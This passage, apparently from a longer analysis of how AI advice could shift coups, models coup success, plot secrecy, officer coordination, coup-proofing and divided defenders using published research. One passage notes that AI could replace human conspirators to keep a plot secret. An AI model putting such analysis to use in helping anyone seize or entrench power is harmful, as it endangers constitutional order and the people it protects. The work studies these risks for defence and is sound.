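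A repair can also open a new gap. Murphy and Stone note that even security fixes sometimes introduce new flaws. If the legislature closed the emergency loophole by giving the constitutional court sole power to end an emergency, the president would have much more to gain from controlling the court. Past measures to prevent coups carried the same risk. An adviser could warn the legislature about this, but the legislature might still have to choose between an old gap and a new one.

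A software company usually wants its flaws fixed, but in an executive coup the plotter may be the person who has to approve the repair. A president who can veto bills or delay appointments may be able to keep every useful gap open. If the legislature can close none of the ten gaps, better search on both sides helps only the president, whose chance of holding at least one gap is 1 − (1 − q)^10, which rises from 65% at q = 0.1 to 99.9% at q = 0.5.

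A legislature has the best chance of closing legal gaps before anyone knows who will be able to exploit them, for example before an election that either party could win. If an emergency law had such a gap, each party's advisers would warn that the other party could exploit it, so both parties would have a reason to vote to fix it. After the election, the winning party might no longer want to.

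## Why a coup is a problem of coordination and secrecy

A coup plan has many parts that all have to work, and plotters who fail risk prison, exile or death, so they can't simply try the next plan. A coup is therefore harder than it appears in the search model, where the president needed only one open vulnerability, or in the common slogan that defenders must stop every plot while plotters need only one working plan.

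### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) merges 14 earlier lists of coups into one. (This is not the Powell who studied commitment problems.) Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt when soldiers or other members of the state elite openly and illegally try to remove the chief executive, and a success when the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. The success rate was between 46% and 56% in every region except Europe, which had only 12 attempts.

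Coup attempts became rarer after a peak in the mid-1960s, but plotters succeeded in 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010. That may be luck, since 18 attempts with even odds would produce at least 12 successes about 12% of the time. The long-run success rate has hardly changed. *Coups and regimes*, which uses data as of October 2024, gives 491 attempts and 245 successes, or 49.9%.

The recent change is mainly in Africa. According to TRT World's *1950 to 2023*, the continent had about four coups a year from 1960 to 2000, then about two a year until 2019. Index on Censorship reports 13 attempts there from 2021 to 2023, eight of them successful. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) describes three attempts within eight weeks in late 2025, in which soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and failed in Benin. Powell and Thyne have since added to their data an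 attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, which the government stopped, according to Black Agenda Report's *Niger Thwarts Attempted Coup* (2026). They expect to revise the data substantially, so the totals may change.

The 50% figure covers only plots that led to an open move. Powell and Thyne leave out other plots and rumours because the press misses many of them and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. In October 2000, Haiti arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and nobody can say whether they would have acted. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses its own rules, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Plotters succeeded in 54% of the open attempts, but the rate falls to 41% if the conspiracies count as failures. The true success rate is probably lower still, since some plotters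 must have given up undetected.

### A plan in which every step must hold

Suppose a coup plan has six independent steps, all of which have to work. If each step has an 80% chance of working, the plan succeeds 26% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 74% of the time. Advice that improves each step by that much can therefore nearly triple the plotters' chances.

Once the defenders know about a plan, their adviser has an easier job, because breaking one step is enough to stop it. If the defenders cut one step's chance of success from 95% to 50%, the whole plan's chance drops from 74% to 39%. Within a single plan, the plotters have the weakest-link objective and the defenders have the best-shot one.

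Plotters have an advantage in choosing a plan, because they can pick the best of many and the defenders may not know which one they picked. But they can usually try only one. If they could try five independent plans with a 26% chance each, at least one would work 78% of the time.

In practice, the steps of a coup are not independent. Several become easier at once if commanders believe the plot will win, and several fail together if they believe it will lose. If each of six steps has an 80% chance of success, the plan works 26% of the time when the steps are independent, and 80% of the time in the extreme case where they all succeed or fail together.

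### Secrecy against recruitment

A larger plot has more units and is more credible, but each new member may defect or inform on the others. The table shows the chance that a plot stays secret if each person who knows about it has the same small, independent chance of giving it away.

| People who know | 1% chance each | 2% chance each | 5% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 8% |
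| 100 | 37% | 13% | 0.6% |

The need for recruits also limits how far plotters can protect a long plan with backups. If a plan has six steps, each with an 80% chance of success, adding a second way to complete each step would raise the plan's chance of success from 26% to 78%. But the extra people could easily increase the risk of exposure enough to outweigh that gain.

AI could change this trade-off, because software can do some of the work of people who might talk. If 50 people know about a plot and each has a 2% chance of leaking it, replacing 30 of them with AI would raise the chance of secrecy from 36% to 67%. Davidson and colleagues want developers to write rules that stop AI systems from assisting with coups, which would make it harder for plotters to replace people with AI.

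But equal advice also helps defenders by making informers more likely. A captain who hears about a plot could ask an adviser how likely it is to succeed. If the honest answer is 20%, informing looks much safer than joining. In a plot of 50 people, raising each person's chance of informing from 1% to 5% cuts the chance that the plot stays secret from 61% to 8%.

### Officers who follow the likely winner

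Even a well-kept plot becomes known when the plotters act, and most of the army then has to decide what to do. Edward Luttwak's handbook on coups treats this stage as a battle that the more competent side wins, while other writers treat it as an election in which officers back the side they prefer. Singh argues in *Seizing power* (2014) that it is a coordination game. Officers don't want to be on the losing side or to fire on their own comrades, so they join the side they expect most other officers to join.

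Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 10 if he prefers that side and at 6 if he does not, and values being on the losing side at −20. He should join the plotters once he thinks their chance of winning is above 54% if he prefers the government, or above 46% if he prefers the plotters. His preference therefore affects his choice only when he puts their chance between 46% and 54%.

The same army can therefore support either outcome, depending on what its officers expect. In the interview with Filan, Davidson uses this logic to explain how a tenth of an army could defeat a government that two thirds of the army supported, if those supporters did not know how many they were. This logic also explains why plotters so often try to control broadcasting, and why most coups involve little bloodshed.

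Singh's cases include the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, in which the plotters had the army's top commanders behind them and far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. Yeltsin's side spread word that the plotters were weak and that their troops were deserting. The plotters became so unsure of their own soldiers that they cancelled the attack on the parliament, and the coup collapsed.

### How Singh tested the idea

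Singh combined a game-theoretic model, 300 hours of interviews and statistics on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. The interviews mostly covered seven attempts in Ghana, where officers told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. In the statistics, senior officers' attempts succeeded more often than those by middle or junior ranks, and success was also linked to the outcomes of earlier coups. Singh interprets both findings as evidence that coups depend on coordination, because generals can more easily persuade others that a coup is already decided, and earlier successes make the next attempt more believable.

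In *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, Sutton (2016) points out that these two patterns are all the statistical support the theory has, and that they fit other explanations. Generals may win because they command more force. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a similar pattern when they sorted 477 attempts by whether the leaders belonged to the political elite. They class Gamal Abdel Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt as one by outsiders and his 1954 coup as one by insiders, because he was a colonel both times but by 1954 sat in the ruling junta. Insiders also have more of everything else that could help, so this result cannot separate coordination from strength either.

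The case studies have problems too. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz notes that Ghana's 1967 attempt failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which suggests that loyalty mattered more than messaging. She also suspects that whether anyone believes the plotters depends on the government's popularity.

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) adds cases from outside Singh's sample. In Germany in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived, and the plot collapsed once officers knew he had survived. In Japan in February 1936, some generals were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters captured a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through a phone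 and crowds surrounded the tanks.

Orbach concludes that ideology and civilians matter more than Singh allows. Singh could reply that the emperor's order worked by changing what each officer expected the others to do. That is fair, but it makes Singh's theory hard to refute, because almost anything that affects a coup can also affect those expectations.

Accounts based on grievances mostly explain why people attempt coups at all. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026) attributes the 2025 events in Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin to a combination of weak institutions, worsening politics and immediate triggers. Singh also accepts in Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) that conditions make coups unlikely in many countries. But grievances can also affect the outcome. According to allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's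 Coup Problem*, the elite unit that helped bring Andry Rajoelina to power in 2009 sided with protesters against him in 2025, after weeks of demonstrations.

Public opinion is a poor guide to what an army will do. In Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a political scientist recalls predicting that Lesotho was unlikely to have a coup because most citizens rejected military rule. Singh challenged her, and she now thinks she was wrong to assume that surveys taken before a coup could predict how the public would react to it.

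### What good forecasts do to undecided officers

If every officer had an excellent adviser, plotters would find it harder to bluff. Suppose ten of an army's 100 commanders are in the plot and the other 90 prefer the government. If the plotters announced that most of the army had joined them, an adviser could tell each of the 90 that only about ten commanders had.

But each commander also needs to know what the others believe. Suppose only 45 of the 90 have an adviser, and the other 45 fall for the announcement and join. The plotters then have 55 commanders. The well-advised commanders would foresee this, and their advisers might correctly tell them to join too. If all 90 have good advisers and know that the others do, the bluff is much more likely to fail. Wide access to good advice could therefore protect a government far better than access for only half of its commanders.

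Better forecasts would not always favour the lawful side, since in the 1991 Soviet coup attempt the defenders were bluffing. A good adviser might have told the plotters either that their troops would obey or that they would not, and only the second forecast would have saved the parliament.

Good forecasts could also lead officers to agree sooner on the likely winner, whichever side that is. In Benin in December 2025, the plotters broadcast from the national television station and held the two most senior army officers hostage. Then Nigeria sent fighter jets, and the West African bloc ECOWAS deployed troops. In Modern Ghana's *Benin’s failed coup*, the scholar who maintains the Colpus dataset of coups argues that this convinced any undecided officers that the loyalists would win. If officers had settled on a winner in the first hours, outside help might have come too late, unless their advisers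 had predicted the intervention. Outside governments already have little time to respond. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) tells American officials that protecting their interests depends heavily on the early hours.

Officers could also end up coordinating through a shared adviser. If they all ask the same AI and it predicts that the government will fall, the prediction may come true because they all heard it. Controlling that answer would then be as useful to plotters as controlling the only radio station once was.

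Better advice would also change which plots go ahead. *Coups and regimes* argues that plotters act only when they have some assurance of success. Suppose ten plots have a 20% chance of success and ten have an 80% chance, and nobody can tell them apart. If all 20 go ahead, ten succeed on average. If good forecasts stop the ten weak ones, eight of the remaining ten succeed on average, so the success rate rises from 50% to 80% even though there are fewer coups. A rising success rate, like the one after 2003, is therefore weak evidence that plotters are getting better at coups.

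### The gradual route

The 50% success rate does not cover executive coups, because Powell and Thyne removed 52 events in which the leader who seized extra power was already in office. A success rate for gradual takeovers would also be hard to calculate, because they have no clear starting date and a president who gives up halfway may never look like a plotter.

Secrecy matters much less on this route. A president can appoint a loyal judge or propose a change to the election law in public, because each step is lawful or at least arguably so. The president also recruits supporters openly, and an official who thinks the president is going too far has no hidden plot to reveal. But the president still has to offer supporters a justification they can accept.

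A failed step also rarely ends the effort, because a president who loses a vote can usually propose something similar the next year. The table shows the chance of completing all six steps when the president can try each one once, twice or three times, assuming every try has the same independent chance of success.

| Chance per try | One try | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 18% | 45% |
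| 80% | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| 95% | 74% | 98.5% | 99.9% |

A president who has an 80% chance per try and three tries at each step is more likely to succeed than military plotters who have a 95% chance at each step but only one try. Being able to wait and try again can therefore matter more than having a better plan. The table overstates the president's chances, because opponents also learn from a failed step, and their adviser could help them prepare for the next try. Elections and term limits also reduce the number of tries. If they left time for only one try at each step, the president's overall chance of success would fall from 95% to 26%.

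Venezuela shows how different the two routes can be. In Powell and Thyne's data, it had 13 coup attempts, all of which failed. Hugo Chávez led one of them, went to prison, and later won the presidency in an election. The country became authoritarian under him and his successor.

Gradual gains in power can also be reversed. In Benin, the government kept opposition candidates out of the 2019 parliamentary elections, and the opposition boycotted the 2021 presidential vote, but opposition candidates could stand again in January 2023. In 2025 President Patrice Talon confirmed he would not seek an unconstitutional third term. The attempted coup came later that year, and the Colpus scholar lists growing autocracy under Talon among its likely causes. A president who gradually weakens the courts and legislature may avoid the risks of a conspiracy, but may also give some officers a reason to plot a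 coup.

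## What the record of coup-proofing shows

Rulers have long looked for weak points in their own governments that soldiers could use against them. Their efforts to deter coups or make them fail, known as coup-proofing, are the best historical evidence on whether defenders can fix vulnerabilities before someone exploits them.

### The methods

Some methods make officers less willing to attempt a coup. The simplest is to pay and equip them well. Jonathan Powell's doctoral dissertation, *Coups and Conflict* (2012), mentions that President Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia even subsidised his soldiers' beer. Rulers also give the most sensitive posts to relatives or members of their own ethnic group. Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) recounts how Saddam Hussein used party files that recorded each member's tribe to fill key positions. Rulers may also purge officers they doubt, or rotate them so often that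 they never build a personal following.

Other methods make a coup harder to carry out. In counterbalancing, a ruler checks the regular army with armed forces outside its command, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a civilian militia. A ruler can also divide intelligence work among several agencies that watch the army and each other and report to the ruler separately. Another method is to keep the whole army weak. The United States cut its army to 700 men within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War, and soon kept only 80 privates and a few officers to guard the stores at two forts.

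Established democracies rely more on a norm that elected civilians give the orders. It works partly because an officer who expects nobody to follow an illegal order has little reason to give one. Powell estimated that a regime halfway between democracy and autocracy had a 5.8% chance of a coup attempt in a given year, compared with 1.1% for the most democratic and most autocratic regimes. He found no clear difference between democracies and autocracies, so civilian norms don't seem to be the only way to keep soldiers out of power.

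### Regimes that stopped having coups

Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, studied how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected their regimes. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. Syria and Iraq had been two of the most coup-prone countries in the world. Yet Hafez al-Asad took power in Syria in 1970 and Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979, and both were still in office when Quinlivan wrote, despite military defeats.

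All three regimes gave critical posts to people with special loyalties, built a second army beside the regular one, ran security agencies that watched each other, encouraged professional skill in the regular army, and paid for all of it. The second army had to be strong enough, loyal enough and close enough to the capital to stop disloyal units there, but it didn't have to be able to win a civil war. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army in distant military cities and placed National Guard units between it and the capital.

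These are case studies of regimes that lasted, so they can't show how many rulers took the same measures and fell anyway. They also don't distinguish preventing coup attempts from defeating them. Holger Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* examines coups across the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. Coups became rarer, but long-serving rulers still ran a high risk of falling to one. Albrecht argues that coup-proofing ended the cycles of repeated coups and gave rulers more time, but didn't necessarily make officers less inclined to attempt a coup.

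### Deterring coups and defeating them

Powell tested coup-proofing on yearly data for 151 countries from 1962 to 2008. Plotters choose when to act, so attempted coups aren't a random sample of possible ones. He therefore used a selection model, which estimates the chance of an attempt together with its chance of success. The figures for spending, armoured vehicles, paramilitaries and the index compare a country at the 20th percentile with one at the 80th.

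| Change in coup-proofing | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| More military spending per soldier | Falls from 3.3% to 1.9% | Falls |
| More armoured vehicles per soldier | Falls by 31% | No clear effect |
| Larger paramilitary forces relative to the army | No clear effect | Falls by 31% |
| Higher score on a counterbalancing index | No clear effect | Falls from 69% to 36% |
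| More separate ground forces | No clear effect | Falls from 77% to 22% |

Money seems to make officers less willing to attempt a coup, while rival forces make attempts more likely to fail. Purges did not clearly reduce attempts, perhaps because they create grievances as well as remove suspects. Mauritania's 2008 coup followed the dismissal of the heads of each branch of its armed forces.

The large drops in the last column are uncertain. The results for paramilitaries and separate ground forces pass only a lenient statistical test, one that chance alone would pass about one time in ten, and the index was available for less than a third of the observations. Powell's article *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which uses data from 1961 to 2000, concluded that generous funding and counterbalancing both deter coup activity. According to a later study of how to measure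 these methods, also called *Coup-proofing*, the article found that paramilitary forces reduced both coup attempts and their success. It found that the number of separate ground forces affected neither, whereas in the dissertation that number had the largest effect on success of any measure. The later study also describes work by Böhmelt and Pilster, who found that coups become less likely up to two equally strong military organisations and more likely beyond that.

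Erica De Bruin agreed with Powell's dissertation that counterbalancing makes coups more likely to fail but doesn't deter attempts. She added that a government that creates a new counterweight is more likely to face an attempt in the following year. *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) combines data on security forces with studies of sixteen coup attempts, and her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) extends that work. She thought earlier data on security forces were inconsistent and covered too few countries and years, so she compiled her own from more than 1,200 sources. *Mapping coercive institutions* (2021) presents these data, which cover 1960 to 2010.

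### Why a counterweight can provoke the coup it would defeat

De Bruin attributes the failures mainly to what members of a counterweight would lose if the coup succeeded. New military rulers would have little reason to keep a rival force, and any promise to keep it would be hard to believe, so the guards or police have a reason to resist even if they dislike the president. Plotters also find it harder to coordinate with units whose commanders they rarely meet, but according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, this mattered much less in her sixteen cases, twelve of which were failed coups.

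When a ruler creates a counterweight, the army also loses money and prestige to the new force. Officers can foresee that a coup will be harder once that force is armed and trained. Like a state whose rival is getting stronger, they have a reason to act early.

An example with invented figures shows how both of De Bruin's findings can be true. Suppose a government faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year, and half of all attempts succeed. Its chance of falling to a coup within ten years is 18%. If it creates a counterweight, the chance of an attempt doubles in the first year, before the counterweight can fight. After that, the chance of an attempt returns to 4% a year, and each attempt is half as likely to succeed. The government's ten-year risk drops to 12%, but for the first three years it is more likely to have fallen than if it had not created the counterweight.

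Good advice for both sides could make that first year more dangerous. The president's adviser might suggest ways to train the force quickly or compensate the army. The officers' advisers would tell them that their best chance of a successful coup was about to disappear, which some might otherwise have noticed too late.

The type of force may matter too. De Bruin found that Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and avoided a successful coup, while the presidents of Ghana, which created a presidential guard, and Mali, which created a popular militia, were overthrown. In her wider data, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no clear effect. Ghana's coup doesn't fit the wider finding on presidential guards, and dividing the data by type leaves fewer cases of each, so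 these results give an adviser only a weak reason to prefer police.

### What coup-proofing costs

A government that protects itself from its army usually weakens it, partly because the obstacles that stop officers from planning a coup also hinder them in planning a battle. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, argues that counterbalancing takes resources from the regular forces and makes it harder for units to work together. He cites research by Pilster and Böhmelt that found lower combat effectiveness.

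Coup-proofing weakened Iraq in its war with Iran. Saddam Hussein kept the Republican Guard, then a single large brigade, out of the initial invasion to protect him. He sent it into the fighting only when the regular forces couldn't take the city of Khorramshahr, and even then a unit went back to the capital to guard the regime. The Popular Army, a party militia with at most about 650,000 members, often collapsed when Iran attacked. Other rulers have limited their forces even in peacetime. Saudi Arabia restricted fuel for its air force's training flights, which shortened their range. According to Böhmelt, Pilster and Tago's *Naval Forces and Civil-Military Relations*, the Ottoman sultan Abdul Hamid II kept his navy in dock for fear that it would aim its guns at his palace.

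An army that fights badly may also struggle against rebels. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies*, examined authoritarian regimes from 1971 to 2011 and found that heavy coup-proofing raised the risk of civil war when the risk of a coup was also high. A ruler who fears a coup is reluctant to send loyal troops away from the capital, which leaves room for an insurgency elsewhere. De Bruin found that coup attempts rarely lead to civil war, but are more likely to do so if the government has an armed counterweight to the army. Her example is the Dominican Republic, where the 1963 coup was bloodless and the 1965 attempt became a civil war. The two sides in such a war may be evenly matched, because the counterweight was meant to match the army.

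Some of these harms fall on people who gain nothing from the ruler's survival. In an interview with Hamilton College, De Bruin said that counterbalancing can also create incentives to repress civilians. Powell found that rulers who coup-proofed heavily were less inclined to start disputes with other states, which neighbouring countries might welcome.

### When the guard is the plotter

A force that can stop a coup in the capital can also carry one out, so it protects the ruler only if it is loyal. Quinlivan's requirements for a parallel army are that it be strong, close to the ruler and outside the regular chain of command, and these traits would also help a group of plotters.

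In July 2023, the commander of Niger's presidential guard, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, detained President Mohamed Bazoum. The army's leaders said they would back the takeover to avoid deadly fighting between the forces. The guard had given Bazoum some protection against a coup by the army, but it had left him exposed to its own commander.

In September 2015, Burkina Faso's presidential guard attempted a coup and failed. Protests broke out, and other governments condemned the coup. Four days after it began, leaders of the regular army, acting as a counterweight to the guard, announced that their troops were marching on the capital to restore the government.

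De Bruin's argument about promises suggests why armies may be less reliable in this role than guards. A guard can expect to lose its privileges or be disbanded if it lets the army take power, but a guard that takes power still needs an army. Nigerien army officers could accept a government led by Tchiani and keep their jobs. Two cases are too few to establish this, and the protests in Burkina Faso probably also mattered.

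Relying on a trusted group carries the same danger. After a series of coups, Syria's officers removed one community after another from positions of power: Kurds from 1954, Sunnis after 1963, then Druzes and Isma'ilis. The remaining leaders were largely Alawites, members of a religious minority, and in 1970 the Alawite general Hafez al-Asad overthrew the Alawite general Salah al-Jadid. In 2025 an elite unit turned against Madagascar's President Rajoelina despite its past loyalty, as Tchiani had turned against Bazoum, though the unit was not a counterweight in De Bruin's sense.

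Closing every vulnerability takes longer when some repairs create new ones. If half of the repairs create one new vulnerability each, a government that starts with ten needs about twenty repairs on average to close them all. If every repair creates one, the number of vulnerabilities never falls.

### Coup-proofing where the danger is greatest

Governments that expect a coup have the most reason to protect themselves, so a useful measure can look harmful. Suppose 50 governments each face a 10% yearly chance of a coup attempt, another 50 face 2%, and a counterweight halves either risk. If 40 governments in the riskier group and 10 in the safer one have counterweights, then on average 4.2% of governments with counterweights face an attempt each year, compared with 3.6% of those without.

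Powell tried to allow for this by including wealth, economic growth, type of regime and time since the last attempt in his model. He estimated that a country had a 38% chance of another attempt one year after a coup attempt, 17% after five years and about 5% after ten. A ruler who created a guard just after surviving a coup attempt would therefore be in danger the next year even if the guard provoked nobody. But rulers also hear rumours that no dataset records. Powell's selection model accounts for plotters' choice of when to act, but not for why some rulers coup-proof and others don't.

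De Bruin looked at the year after a new counterweight appeared, so the counterweight at least came before the coup attempts she counted. She acknowledged that she couldn't rule out that rulers created counterweights because they already faced a higher risk of a coup.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. Timoneda and colleagues argue that a coup attempt can give a dictator an opportunity to sharply increase personal control. A ruler may also wait to purge officers until they are too weak to resist. Studies that credit the purge with all the calm that follows would then overestimate its effect, because the officers were already weak.

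The finding that coups against counterbalanced governments fail more often is harder to explain away. If rulers create counterweights when plotters are strong, coups against those rulers should succeed more often, but they succeed less often. De Bruin also checked whether the army's strength could explain the result, and found only weak links between military strength and either coup success or counterbalancing.

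### Whether better advice would have saved them

Some rulers fell, or nearly fell, because they didn't know how to protect themselves. Mobutu Sese Seko, who seized power in Zaire in 1965, first tried to build a professional army with foreign training and an external mission, much as the political scientist Samuel Huntington recommended. Within a year, senior officers had forced him to dismiss his prime minister. He then divided the forces into competing units, and by 1980 Zaire ranked in the top tenth of countries on two measures of counterbalancing. He ruled for more than 30 years. An excellent adviser might have recommended dividing the forces from the start, which would have helped Mobutu but probably not Zaire.

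Quinlivan suggested that Luttwak's handbook might have taught governments more about preventing coups than it taught plotters about staging them. Like Mao's book on guerrilla warfare, it was available to everyone but more useful to the side that could act on it, in this case the side with a treasury and an army. Nobody knows how much the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria learned from it, and according to Quinlivan they also learned by trial and error.

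An adviser could also help a president choose coup-proofing methods that suit the threat. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that, in the Middle East and North Africa, counterbalancing and a larger share of spending on defence work better against coups by senior officers, while social spending works better against coups by junior officers. Ülgül and Demir concluded from Turkey's experience that a country with a politically ambitious army needs several kinds of coup-proofing at once. A president advised only by generals might easily miss both findings.

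But researchers have settled little beyond this. According to *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, they have tested about a hundred possible causes of coups without reaching a consensus. A superhuman adviser would have the same few hundred attempts to learn from.

Poor governments may know how to prevent coups but lack the money to do it. When Powell left military spending per soldier out of his model, the estimated chance of a coup attempt was 2.2% a year at the 80th percentile of national income and 3.5% at the 20th. When he included it, the effect of income disappeared. He concluded that wealth prevents coups mainly because it pays for coup-proofing. An adviser could find some savings, but a government that can't pay its army will struggle to fund another force.

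Distrust is harder still to overcome. The Alawites made up 12% of Syria's population. Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 joined the security forces, there would be about 14 of them per 1,000 Syrians. The United States has about 2 police officers per 1,000 people, and places with serious internal conflict have up to 20 members of the security forces per 1,000. A ruler who trusts only one small group soon runs out of people to appoint, but recruiting more widely means relying on officers whose loyalty is uncertain and who would also have an adviser to help them hide their doubts.

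Politics limits what a ruler can do even with reliable information. Mobutu wanted to make his dismissed prime minister the defence minister, but the army made him promise not to. Officers have strong reason to block measures that would weaken them, so a ruler who needs their support may have to leave a known vulnerability in place.

Coup-proofing protects whoever controls the government, whether or not they hold power lawfully. In the imaginary country, the president could set up a well-paid guard, give its command to a loyal general and move independent officers to distant posts. These measures would make a military coup less likely to succeed, but they would also weaken the officers most likely to refuse an unlawful order during an executive coup. The legislature's adviser would see both effects and might recommend a law requiring a legislative vote on the guard's budget and commander,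 but the president could veto it.

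## United plotters and divided defenders

The weakest-link theorem assumes a single defender with a single budget, but a real constitution is defended by judges, legislators, officers, civil servants and journalists. Each decides separately whether to resist and faces personal consequences for resisting, whereas the president can decide alone. Giving every defender an excellent adviser does not make them act together.

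### Who pays for a shared defence

In 1983 Hirshleifer, the economist who proposed the difference formula, compared ways that separate contributions can combine into a shared good. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates them with city walls. A city's safety may depend on the total effort of everyone who builds its wall, or on the wall's lowest stretch, which depends on the builder who did least. If the city has several walls, its safety may depend only on the highest.

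Suppose three institutions each gain 10 if the lawful order survives. It survives with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the effort of whichever institution does least. If the others keep up, an institution gains 10e^(−x) from one more unit of effort. If each unit also lowers its payoff by c, it stops adding effort when e^(−x) = c/10, so the highest survival chance it will support is 1 − c/10.

| Cost per unit of effort | Best outcome when each decides alone | Outcome with the largest total gain |
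|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 and 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 1, 1 and 4 | 60% | 80% |

If resisting is equally burdensome for all three institutions, none gains by shirking, because the whole defence weakens as soon as one does less. If the burdens are unequal, the institution that finds resistance most burdensome sets the level for all three. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to a diagram in his original article, Hirshleifer (1985) puts the outcome at the most the less willing party would ever contribute, which is below the efficient level.

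In the example, raising the survival chance from 60% to 80% would leave the reluctant institution 0.8 worse off overall and each of the others 1.3 better off. The others could pay it to do more, but only if they trusted it to spend the money on resisting.

The 60% figure is the best case. If each institution expects the others to do nothing, they all do nothing, and none can improve matters alone. Varian points out that this doesn't happen if the defenders act in turn, because the first knows that the others will match a reasonable effort. He assumes, however, that they know one another's costs. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, found that when each participant knows only its own cost, even the best equilibrium is inefficient. An adviser that works only for the constitutional court has the same problem, since it can't be sure how much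 the army's commanders fear losing their posts.

When one successful defender is enough, each is tempted to leave the job to the others. If the three institutions each had a cost of 2 and only the greatest effort counted, one would act, the other two would do nothing, and the order would survive 80% of the time. The three would gain most in total if the one that acted worked harder and raised the chance to 93%, but it considers only its own benefit. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments confirming that people free-ride least when the smallest contribution counts and most when only the largest does. Redundancy makes the plotters' task harder, but it also gives each defender more reason to wait for another.

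Varian shows that a legal standard can solve the problem of reluctant defenders by making anyone who did less than the required amount pay for the others' losses if the defence fails. In politics, though, a court would impose that penalty only if the lawful order survived, so an official who gives in to a successful plot has little to fear from the old law.

### Two groups and one ruler

Varian's defenders all want the same thing, but a president can change what some of them want by paying them. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Citizens can stop a ruler who violates rights if enough of them resist, but they must agree on what counts as a violation, which is hard because their interests differ.

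*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) assigns numerical payoffs to Weingast's game. Each cell in the table gives the payoffs to the president, group A and group B, in that order. When the president takes from a group, the group loses 6 and the president gains 3, because half of what the president takes is destroyed. The president can pass 1 of those 3 to the other group.

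| President's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves both alone | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Takes from A, pays B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

If the president takes from both groups, each does best to resist if it thinks the other's chance of resisting is above one in six. A group that puts the chance at 10% expects 1.6 from resisting and 2 from waiting, so an honest adviser would tell it to wait. If both groups hold that belief, both advisers are right, but each group gets 2 instead of the 7 it would have got if both had resisted.

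Each group needs more confidence in the others as the number of groups rises. Suppose the payoffs stay the same but resistance works only if all five groups join, and each decides independently. A group then needs to believe that each of the others is at least 64% likely to resist. With ten groups, the figure is 82%.

Taking from A alone is safer for the president, who gives up 1 to keep group B from resisting. B gets 9 if it stays quiet and 7 if it helps A win, so it stays quiet whatever it expects A to do. A expects this and gives in too.

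Together the two groups get 11 if they submit and 14 if they resist, so a clever adviser would see that A could offer B a payment of 3 for its help, leaving B with 10 and A with 4. But B would have to resist before A paid, and A would then have no reason to pay. Although the advisers can easily find this deal, the groups need someone to enforce it, and in a struggle over the courts there may be nobody who can.

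### Playing the game again and again

Weingast's answer was to repeat the game. The groups can adopt a rule that each resists any violation, including one that benefits it, as long as the other has always done the same. If either ever fails to resist a violation, neither will resist again, and the president will take from both in every later round. B then gives up 2 now to avoid losing 6 in each later round. This is worthwhile if B values the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one. The president foresees this and leaves both groups alone.

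Cason and Mui found a weakness in this solution. The president can also remember who did what, and if a favoured group resists, can punish it by making it the next victim. B might side with A today, become the target tomorrow, and find that A has accepted B's old place as the favoured group.

They tested this on 522 students, some in fixed groups of three and others with new partners every round. Leaders attempted to take from someone in 92.5% of rounds when partners changed each time. Attempts were less common when the same three people played for 50 rounds, but leaders still made them in 67% of rounds (both figures leave out the first 20 rounds). In one set of eight-round games, the favoured player resisted alone in the first round of nine games, and the leader turned on that player in eight of them.

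When Cason and Mui shuffled the players' labels each round, so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted, favoured players resisted 30% of the time instead of 13%. Secret ballots in legislatures and unsigned court rulings may protect defenders in the same way.

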